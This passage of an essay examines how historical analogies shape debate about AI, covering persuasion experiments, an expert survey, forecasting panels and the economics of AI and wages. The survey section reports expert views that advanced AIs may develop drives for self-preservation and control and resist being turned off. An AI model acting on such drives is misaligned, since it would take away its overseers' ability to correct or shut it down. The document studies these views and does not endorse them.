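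The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. Reading about rising crime pushed people toward enforcement whatever the wording. On a scale from 0 (a person's top two measures were both reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in a Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in an American one. Steen and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 967 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran a final experiment with 1,026. By their counts, 53 percent of those who read about crime as a beast put an enforcement measure first, compared with 55 percent for a virus and 56 percent for a problem.

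A difference in method might explain part of this. Steen and colleagues had people rank five ready-made measures, whereas the students in 2011 wrote down whatever came to mind, and a metaphor may have more influence on what comes to mind than on a choice from a list. That can't be the whole explanation, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found an effect on which information people requested when they chose from a list. They reported the effect again in two new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), but noted that public opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime and that results depend on carefully controlled materials. A passing metaphor seems to have a small effect that appears in some experiments and not others, depending on the details. Such an effect probably doesn't explain the difference between someone who thinks AI takeover is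 ridiculous and someone who expects it.

A fuller appeal to history may sway people more than a single word does. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about an imaginary crisis and a president's response to it. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. Some respondents also read an argument in which the president cited the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia before he took more. Other scenarios used the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Bosnian War, Vietnam and the Philippine-American War. On average, the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher when an analogy was added.

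This is good evidence that a precedent can move an audience, but the comparison group in that figure had heard no justification. When Blair and colleagues had the president cite experts from the Defense and State Departments instead, they couldn't distinguish the effect from that of the Munich analogy, though the analogy did beat an appeal to the president's gut. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving a respectable reason, whether or not it is historical. The analogies also raised people's opinion of the president's personal qualities by 14.2 points and their expectations of success by 7.8. Similarly, someone who hears an AI researcher mention the printing press might think more highly of the researcher without adopting the printing press as a model for AI.

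The Vietnam and Philippine analogies had no statistically significant effect. In that scenario, the president ordered a limited strike on Iran's nuclear facilities and cited the two wars to argue against regime change. Blair and colleagues suspect that the analogies failed because the president used them to reject an alternative rather than to directly support the chosen policy. If so, listeners need to see how a precedent leads to the conclusion, and "AI is the new electricity" may do little to persuade someone who is wondering about extinction.

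### Choosing a comparison that fits

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the comparison. People in the AI debate choose their own from many, and an experiment about a lawsuit suggests how they might do so. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, had students judge an invented libel case in which a software company, Quest, sued an investor named Smith. Smith had posted a damaging message about Quest on the internet, and the company went bankrupt soon afterward. Quest compared the internet to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, while Smith compared it to a telephone system, which is not.

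Before they knew anything about the case, the students rated the two comparisons as separate questions. They mildly agreed with both, averaging around 1 on a scale from −5 to 5, and those who would later find for Quest gave ratings similar to those who would later find for Smith. After the verdict, students who found for Quest agreed with the newspaper analogy and rejected the telephone analogy, while those who found for Smith did the reverse. Across the 48 students in the main analysis, the correlation between the two ratings fell from 0.28 to −0.65. The students split 26 to 22 on the verdict, yet three quarters of them rated their confidence in it at one of the top two levels out of five.

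Half of the students had also rated the arguments partway through, when they had given only a preliminary leaning and were expecting to hear another judge's ruling. Their ratings had already shifted by then and did not shift significantly again, which suggests that the students did not simply decide first and pick an analogy afterward. Holyoak and Simon conclude that people reason in both directions at once. Each argument moves a person toward a verdict, and the emerging verdict changes how strong each argument seems, until the arguments and the verdict fit together. One possible objection is that a preliminary leaning already amounts to a verdict, although 6 of the 30 students who gave one later switched sides.

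One attitude did predict the outcome. Before seeing the case, the future supporters of Quest were much more favorable to regulating the internet by law than the future supporters of Smith (an average of 1.96, against −1.09). Holyoak and Simon suggest that for some students this attitude may have started all the later changes, including the change in analogy. That looks more like the third explanation than either of the others, since an opinion the students already held led to both the verdict and the analogy.

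The students may also have misremembered their initial views. In a smaller experiment, 18 of them tried a week after the verdict to recall the ratings they had first given. On an index where negative numbers favor Smith, those who had found for him remembered a score of −1.32, but their actual score had been −0.30. The difference between the two sides' memories fell just short of statistical significance, so this is only suggestive. If the same thing happens with AI, a researcher who says that the gorilla problem changed their mind could be sincere but wrong about which came first, the analogy or the view.

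People also see more similarity in a precedent when it supports a conclusion they favor. *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (Braman and Nelson, 2007) reports two experiments in which participants read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination lawsuit and an earlier case cited as precedent. Participants were more likely to find the earlier case analogous if its outcome supported their policy views. The bias was clearest when the two cases were moderately similar. Legal training didn't appear to reduce it, even though lawyers are trained to compare cases. AI is moderately similar to many things, including electricity, the printing press and a new species, so this bias could easily affect arguments about it.

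Political scientists have looked for the same pattern in real decisions. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, Taylor and Rourke (1995) studied how members of Congress decided whether to go to war with Iraq during the Persian Gulf crisis of 1991. Supporters of war could cite Munich as a warning against appeasement, and opponents could cite Vietnam as a warning against intervention. They concluded that ideology and party determined the members' choices, and that the analogies were mostly justifications after the fact. On this account, members would have voted much the same way without the Munich analogy, though their speeches would have been different.

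Presidents have also been selective. Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* points out that American leaders avoided mentioning Munich in crises where they saw a greater risk of war with the Soviet Union or China. Eisenhower did not invoke it when the Soviets suppressed the Hungarian uprising. The parallel was available, since a weak country was facing an aggressor there too, but he did not want to intervene.

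Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, reached the opposite conclusion about the American decisions of 1965 to intervene in Vietnam. Drawing on interviews with senior officials and on declassified documents, he argues that leaders use analogies to help them decide, not only to defend decisions they have already made. He finds that three analogies can account for America's choices: Munich, the Korean War, and Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 battle in which Vietnamese forces defeated the French. Khong also thinks that policymakers often use analogies poorly, which fits this account, because a precedent can mislead leaders only if they reason from it.

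These two findings can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of decisions. A member of Congress casts a yes-or-no vote, usually on a question where the party has a position, and must explain it to constituents. Officials planning a war choose among several courses of action, and their party has little to say about most of them, so it makes sense that precedents would influence the officials more. In the AI debate, deciding whether to worry about extinction looks more like the vote in Congress, while designing an inspection agency looks more like planning a war. A researcher who studies the Baruch Plan for help with that design may well learn something they did not already believe.

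Neither study settles the direction of cause and effect, though. Documents from private meetings can show that officials used an analogy when they had no public to persuade, but the officials may still have been persuading themselves, as Holyoak and Simon's students seem to have done with no audience. And if ideology determined both the votes and the choice between Munich and Vietnam, Taylor and Rourke's result supports the third explanation as much as the second.

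### AI as a tool or as an agent

For AI, the obvious candidate for a common cause is how people picture the technology. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such pictures among AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5.

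The answers formed two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that claims of catastrophic risk are overstated, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field writes that the first group sees AI as like other software, while the second sees future AIs as more like species. The division resembles the one between design and emergence in Koçak and colleagues' podcast study.

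This fits the third explanation well but doesn't establish it. None of the nine statements mentions a historical precedent, so the survey links people's picture of AI to how worried they are, but not to the precedent they choose. Several of the statements that define the clusters are also about danger rather than about what AI is. Someone who thinks we can always switch AI off has more or less said that it won't take over, so some of the correlation between the tool picture and low concern comes from how the clusters were defined. Field's averages for each profession allow a rough check, because two of the statements describe what AI will be like and two describe how dangerous it is.

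| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

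Safety researchers and academics differed by about half a point or less on what AI will be like, but by more than a point and a half on how dangerous it is. The academics leaned slightly toward agreeing both that AIs will want to preserve themselves and that the risks are overstated. These numbers are shaky because the sample included only a handful of safety researchers, but the tool and agent pictures seem to explain less of the disagreement about risk than the cluster names imply.

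Field also asked how well people knew some concepts from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Of the experts, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that concept well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

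Field infers from these correlations that some skepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That could be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, and the correlations don't show which came first. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program, which also funded the survey, and they could be expected both to know the vocabulary and to be worried.

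The survey did include a randomized test, in which each expert read one of four texts and then rated the statements again. One was Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern, and another was a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, focuses its warning on technologies other than AI, so it comes closest to testing a precedent. The fourth was a WIRED article that avoided the subject of extinction. Concern about AI rose slightly after the reading, but Field couldn't show that the texts caused the increase, and readers of very different texts responded similarly.

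Field takes this resistance as support for the idea that experts have robust, coherent worldviews. The small sample could also explain it, since only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. A better test of the first explanation would be to give everyone the same facts about AI, vary only the precedent (perhaps the printing press for some and the arrival of humans for others), and then ask them for a probability of catastrophe.

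Even a clear result from such a test might be hard to interpret, because a precedent can also suggest what kind of thing AI is. Telling a newcomer that AI is like a new species implies that it is an agent. If the newcomer then becomes worried, the precedent has caused the worry, but it may have done so only by making AI seem like an agent. To find out whether the history itself mattered, the researchers would need another group who were told that AI will be an agent with its own goals but heard nothing about species.

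### The same question nine months apart

Experts' comparisons also change over time, as a survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute has recorded directly. The survey, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks its members which past technologies AI will match in impact by 2040. The institute says the panel's experts include leading computer scientists and economists, staff of AI companies and specialists in AI policy. The panel also surveys members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

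Panelists divide 100 percent among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. The table shows the average answers from spring 2026, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The share in the lowest row was calculated from the others.

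| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity, the automobile | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower, technology of the decade or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |

The expected level of such an answer is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. Someone who gives even odds to levels 7 and 8 has an expected level of 7.5. The institute asked the question in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' mean would have risen by the same amount if each of them had moved a fifth of their probability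 up one level.

The most popular comparison among superforecasters also changed, from a technology of the decade in 2025 (38 percent) to a technology of the century by the following spring (43 percent). Among experts, the share who thought a technology of the century was the most likely match grew from 38 to 53 percent.

AI and what people knew about it changed in those nine months, but the history of credit cards and electricity did not. The natural explanation is that panelists revised their expectations of AI and then picked past technologies to match, so their beliefs at least partly determined the comparison. Some of the movement is probably noise. Most participants (74 percent) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent moved up by more than one level and 11 percent moved down by more than one.

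The format of the question also favors this result because it asks people to express a forecast as a comparison. Someone who brings up electricity unprompted in an interview may not be expressing a forecast, and the panel can't show whether a comparison later influences the beliefs of the person who uses it. It does show that people can change their comparison without any new historical evidence, which would be hard to explain if they simply took their views of AI from a favorite precedent.

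This movement doesn't show that the panelists became more worried, because the scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad. The printing press, the optimists' precedent, is at level 9, one step below the rise of humans, the pessimists' precedent. In the same survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public. Yet the public expected the smallest impact, with a mean level of 7.25. A panelist who moves from electricity to the rise of humans might expect extinction, or might expect AI to do as much for people as civilization has done.

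## Will human workers fare like past workers or like horses?

The debate about jobs has the clearest pair of rival precedents. Optimists about work compare people facing AI to those who faced looms, tractors and cash machines, whose descendants mostly ended up with different jobs and better pay. Pessimists compare them to horses, which engines put out of work for good. Someone can be a pessimist about jobs without expecting a catastrophe. Both histories are well documented, and both include the tractor, which sent farmhands to look for work in town and left farm horses with almost nothing to do. To choose between the precedents, we need to know what allowed farmhands to find other work and whether AI would leave it intact.

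### The Luddite fallacy and the weavers' losses

Economists call the belief that machines cause lasting mass unemployment the Luddite fallacy, after the English textile workers who destroyed machinery in the early nineteenth century because they feared for their livelihoods. The evidence against this belief is strong. Autor (2015) notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that farms employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and only 2 percent in 2000, mostly because of technology. If nothing had replaced those jobs, more than a third of the workforce would have been idle. Yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century, even as women joined the labor market in large numbers.

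Autor's explanation is that most jobs combine many tasks, and when a machine takes over some of them, the rest become more valuable. American banks had about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010, but the number of tellers rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers but became cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches (deregulation helped), and tellers spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards. People also spend their rising incomes on other things. Cars destroyed most of the work of blacksmiths and stable hands, but motorists' demand for motels and fast food created new jobs.

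Autor and three colleagues later estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. This may be the best single figure against the Luddite fallacy, though it doesn't show that the people who lost old jobs got the new ones. Autor also warns that no economic law guarantees everyone a living from their work.

The slogan omits how badly some textile workers fared. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how automation in the British cotton industry first helped hand-loom weavers and then ruined them. Machines took over spinning first. Turning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labor in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. The supply of cheap yarn raised demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and possible at home, so many former spinners took it up. In the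 trade's golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

Then factories began to weave by machine, and the weavers had no comparable trade to move into. Their average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Job counts alone would not have shown how badly the weavers were doing, because the number of hand-loom weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and was still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s.

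The power loom probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and weavers' rates for some cloth had been falling since 1800, when almost all weaving was still done by hand. Much of the early decline may have happened because too many people entered a trade that was easy to learn. The later effect of the machines is much clearer, because by the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

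The economist David Ricardo saw some of this as a member of Parliament. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* saying he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, there would be no demand for labor. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, although nobody has pinpointed when he changed his view.

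Workers in general waited decades to share in the gains from industrialization. Allen (2009) calls this delay *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the English working class in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent and the average real wage by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen argues that the new inventions made capital scarce and profitable, so profits rose from about 20 percent of national income to over 40 percent. Owners reinvested much of that money, and by mid-century the country had built up enough capital for wages to grow along with productivity. Someone who took up weaving at 20 in 1806 was already 54 in 1840, before most of this wage growth occurred.

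Some historians dispute parts of this account. Gregory Clark thinks manual workers' incomes grew faster than output, though Allen finds his figures unconvincing. *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2022) agrees with Allen that the purchasing power of wages lagged behind output per worker, but finds that labor's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made. In that case, capitalists took less of the gain than Allen believes, but workers' living standards still lagged behind output.

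Daron Acemoglu's work with the economist Pascual Restrepo helps explain why the outcome eventually improved. Automation takes tasks away from workers, which can lower demand for labor, but new tasks that need people raise it again. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, such tasks became central to British industrialization no earlier than the 1830s, when the railway age began, and became widespread only after about 1850. Workers also had little power to demand a share of the gains, since fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. The precedent is therefore reassuring only if new machines also lead to new tasks for people, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

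### Why horses found no new work

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their central role in production, as horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 article in *Foreign Affairs*, that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railroads had replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph had replaced the Pony Express. By 1960 only three million horses were left. They suggest that someone in the early 1900s might have dismissed worries about the horse as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", a play on the lump of labor fallacy, which is the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* makes the same point over a longer period. For centuries before 1900, the number of horses per person held steady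 or rose, and every prediction of their demise was wrong.

Early machines affected horses much as cash machines affected bank tellers. Railways took over long-distance haulage, but horses still pulled wagons and carriages over short distances and plowed fields. The internal combustion engine could do nearly all of that remaining work. A farmhand who lost work to a tractor could learn to drive one or work in a motel, but a horse could offer only its strength and speed, which engines now supplied more cheaply almost everywhere.

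Lower pay couldn't save the horses either. Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that England had 3.25 million working horses at the peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always a wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, he adds, but it would not have paid for their feed. Suppose a tractor costs $10 a day and does the work of ten horses. A farmer will pay at most $1 for a day of a horse's work, so if the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer stops keeping it. To save the horse, someone would have to find it a task worth more than $1.50 a day that an engine couldn't do more cheaply. A few such tasks exist, including racing and riding lessons, because the customers want a horse.

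In his essay *Horses* (2025), Andy Jones of Anthropic points out that engines improved steadily for about two centuries, but most horses disappeared within a few decades, once engines had become good enough to replace them. If human work follows the same pattern, workers could adapt for a long time and still face a sudden change later.

The comparison with past workers is also weakest here. Looms, tractors and cash machines supplied power or followed a fixed routine. People still did the general reasoning, and only they could do the new tasks that those machines created. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in all labor tasks. Such technology could also do any new tasks that arose.

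### What comparative advantage does for wages

The economics writer Noah Smith replies to the horse analogy by arguing that people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than them at everything. He makes this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion in 2024 and again with clarifications in 2026. He relies on Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. In Smith's example, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but pays the secretary to type anyway, because his time is limited and he earns more by making deals. AI is also limited, by the supply of computing power, so an hour of AI spent on one job is not available for another.

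The argument shows that people could find something to do. To see what it implies for their pay, suppose that AI can do the same task as a person. Let c be what an hour of AI costs, or what that hour would be worth in its best other use. If the AI produces 100 reports an hour, each one costs c ÷ 100, and nobody will pay a person more than that for an equally good report. The highest hourly wage for the task is therefore

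c × (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour).

For a person who writes one report an hour, the limit is 2 cents an hour if c is $2. If AI is scarce and c is $500, the limit is $5 an hour. In both cases the person can have a comparative advantage in writing reports and can find work, but hardly anyone could live on 2 cents an hour.

The case looks much better with Smith's own numbers. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Smith concludes that the AI should do the engineering and leave the medicine to the human. By the formula, c is $2,000 and the human does a fifth as much as the AI, so the limit on the doctor's pay is $400. This is more than the doctor's work is worth, so competition from AI doesn't hold down the doctor's wage. But suppose there is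 so much AI that, after all the valuable engineering is done, another hour of it is worth only $100. The AI can then move into medicine too, and the limit on the doctor's pay falls to $20.

Barnett makes the same objection without the arithmetic, arguing that a person can always find a job by accepting a low enough wage, so the existence of jobs is not very reassuring. Horses also had a comparative advantage, and Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, reports that this was one of the most common responses to an earlier essay arguing that AGI would not make human labor worthless. Smith takes the objection seriously and says that his argument shows only what is possible; whether it happens depends on c.

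### Will AI stay scarce?

Smith doesn't think c will fall just because AI becomes abundant. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of what AI produces, so the value of AI's best use goes up "without limit". He suggests that people in a very rich society might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a formal model to reach a different conclusion. He assumes that computers can eventually do any work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it (energy and logistics are plausible examples), and supplementary if the economy can. In the model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, because a bottleneck task that only people did would hold the economy back as the output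 of everything else grew.

This is consistent with Ricardo, who never showed that both sides must specialize completely. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and determines their relative price. In Restrepo's model, AI is the large partner. In the long run, each extra unit of computing power adds a constant amount, A, to output. The wage for any skill used in bottleneck work settles at A times the computing power needed to replace it, and wages for work that AI leaves to people stay below that level. This is the same limit as before, with a c that neither falls to zero nor rises forever.

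A second version of the model, in which AI also does scientific research, fits Smith's view better. In this version, the research makes all computing power more productive, and wages rise as well. But in both versions, labor's share of income falls toward zero, because the supply of computing power keeps growing and the supply of people doesn't.

More surprisingly, Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce there what they produced before, so an efficient economy must pay workers as a group at least that much. Individual workers could still earn less. The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production needs land and energy too, the people in the zone would have to compete with AI for them.

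Horses lost that kind of competition. Food was getting cheaper, so according to Smith the scarce resources were urban land for stables and the human time needed to look after the animals. Smith thinks energy could be the scarce resource for people, if the owners of AI bid up its price until others can't afford fuel or food. In 2026 he described his essay as an argument for some kind of limit on data centers, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need. He also thinks the problem may never arise, because chip factories are so expensive that constraints other than energy will limit the supply of computing power first. Restrepo is also fairly relaxed about it, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

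Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run. He uses a standard model in which output depends on technology, labor, capital and a fixed supply of land, and the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. AI that can replace people has the same effect as a huge increase in the number of workers. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponents on labor, capital and land are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If labor increases tenfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 percent. If capital also increases tenfold, the wage falls by only 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would offset that.

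Faster innovation could therefore keep wages rising, which Barnett thinks plausible for many years after AGI arrives. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, Barnett expects wages to fall toward the cost of running an AI worker, which could be less than the cost of feeding a human one. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Physical limits are too far off to give much support to the first figure. A crash within 20 years would more likely happen because AI workers multiply much faster than the factories, roads and other capital they need.

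Recent prices suggest that scarcity hasn't kept c high so far. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a September 2026 report found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Customers with other uses for the same chips also bid for them, so these prices should already reflect much of what Smith means by opportunity cost. The table shows how the highest wage for a task would change if the price of an hour of AI started at an invented $500 and fell 13-fold a year.

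| | Cost of an AI hour | AI does twice as much as a person | Ten times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | $250 | $50 | $5 |
| After one year | $38 | $19 | $3.85 | $0.38 |
| After two years | $3 | $1.48 | $0.30 | $0.03 |

The trend may not last, and it doesn't cover tasks that AI cannot yet do. The number of AI workers is also still limited. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. If they ran day and night and did as much in an hour as a person does, they would match about 140 million to 720 million people working 40 hours a week. That is a lot compared with the American workforce of roughly 170 million, but not with the world's workforce of about 3.5 billion. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models,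 and an employer will use the cheapest model that can do the job. The best AI could therefore stay scarce for some time without giving much protection to people whose work a cheaper model can do.

### Will some tasks stay human?

The limit on wages applies only to tasks that AI can do, so people could escape it by doing something else. Unlimited human wants don't guarantee that there will be such work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that demand for transportation has grown enormously since 1900, but demand for horses hasn't. People have to want something that only other people can provide. Brynjolfsson and McAfee think such wants are the strongest reason to expect human work to last, and give the examples of coaches, therapists, live performers and the staff of a favorite bar.

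Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive much better alternatives. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the best human therapists and available at any hour, and asks whether patients would still insist on a human. He expects some human work to remain in areas such as hospitality and live performance, but without rising wages. That conclusion depends on his assumption that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch. If someone wants to hear a violinist because the violinist is human, no amount of computing power can replace that, and the limit on wages doesn't apply. But demand of this kind may be small. People still want horses for riding and racing, but that demand supports only a fraction of the old horse population. Nobody knows what share of a larger income people would spend on human company.

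Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe both precedents as scenarios in a single model. They rank the tasks that people can do by complexity and assume that automation proceeds from the simplest to the most complex. If task complexity has no upper limit, and enough of the work is very complex, people never run out of things to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse when automation reaches it, or earlier if automation outpaces the growth of capital. The many new jobs since 1940 fit the first scenario, but machines couldn't do most of those jobs when people took them.

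In 2015 Autor thought that tasks requiring judgment and common sense would remain very difficult to automate. Programmers can't write down the rules for these tasks because people know more than they can explain, a problem he called Polanyi's paradox. He saw that machine learning might get around this by using examples, but he found the results uneven, citing an IBM computer that answered a quiz question about American cities with "Toronto". Language models have since learned a great deal of this tacit knowledge from examples, so this part of his case has held up poorly. His argument about bundled tasks has held up better. As long as a job includes one essential task that AI can't do, automating the others can make the worker more valuable.

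In that situation, good wages don't always mean a job is safe. Restrepo shows that if automation is limited by progress in algorithms rather than by computing power, workers with a skill that AI still lacks can earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when AI learns the last of their tasks. Hand-loom weavers similarly did best in the years after machines had taken over spinning and before machines could weave.

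The early employment evidence is mixed. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford studied American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent in relative terms since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole American labor market over roughly the same period and found no discernible disruption. Both findings could be right, since young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

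Neither result favors one precedent over the other. Young workers who can't get a first job in programming may move into other work, as the spinners did. Steady total employment fits either precedent at this stage, because the number of American horses was still growing in 1900. The weavers' history suggests looking at pay as well as jobs, since their wages collapsed while their trade kept growing.

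### Property and votes

Unlike horses, people can own the machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that individuals own, directly or indirectly, all the private wealth in capitalist societies, so people could live on income from capital even if their labor were worth little. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even though wages would collapse. Their *Life after work* was published by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In his earlier article, Barnett also specified that he was predicting low wages, not starvation, because people could also live on dividends, government support or charity.

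This is a weak safeguard for many people, because they own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 percent of total wealth. Being a consumer doesn't help someone with no income, and businesses can make money by selling to the owners of capital instead. Most people would need some way to share in the returns on capital. Alaska does this on a small scale by putting part of its oil revenue into a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014.

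Unlike horses, people can vote, as Alaskans did to set up that fund. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can also revolt if governments ignore them. The weavers had no vote but tried to use political pressure. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Most adults in democracies are in a much stronger position today, but some of their power comes from employers and governments needing their work. A strike does not threaten an employer who can replace the strikers with software.

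## How can one historical episode both reassure and alarm?

Two people who disagree about jobs can see that they have compared AI to different things when one cites workers and the other cites horses. But opponents also draw opposite lessons from the same episode. Yann LeCun and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both cite the printing press, and both are right about the main facts. In 2026 LeCun credited it with mass literacy and the Enlightenment. Harari treats it as a warning in his 2024 book *Nexus*, pointing out that a witch-hunting manual far outsold Copernicus's book on the motions of the planets.

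| Episode | Agreed facts | Reassuring reading | Alarming reading | Where the readings part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Cheap books spread literacy and science, and also religious conflict | The gains were large and lasting | Several generations suffered first | How long a period to judge, and whose welfare to count |
| Nuclear weapons | No use in war since 1945, but several close calls | Deterrence and safeguards work | People were lucky | What a near miss is evidence of |
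| Year 2000 bug | Expensive repairs, then few failures | The fear was inflated | The repairs prevented a disaster | What would have happened without repairs |
| Recombinant DNA | Strict rules in the 1970s, and no disaster since | The danger was small | The precautions held | What would have happened without the rules |

The last column contains four choices: the time horizon, whose welfare counts, what would have happened without precautions, and whether a near miss shows danger or robustness. Historical evidence can help answer the questions about precautions and near misses, but not the question of whose welfare counts.

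### The printing press over one century and three

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Economists had looked for an effect of printing on the productivity of whole economies and found none. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities instead. Cities where printers had set up presses before 1500 grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities.

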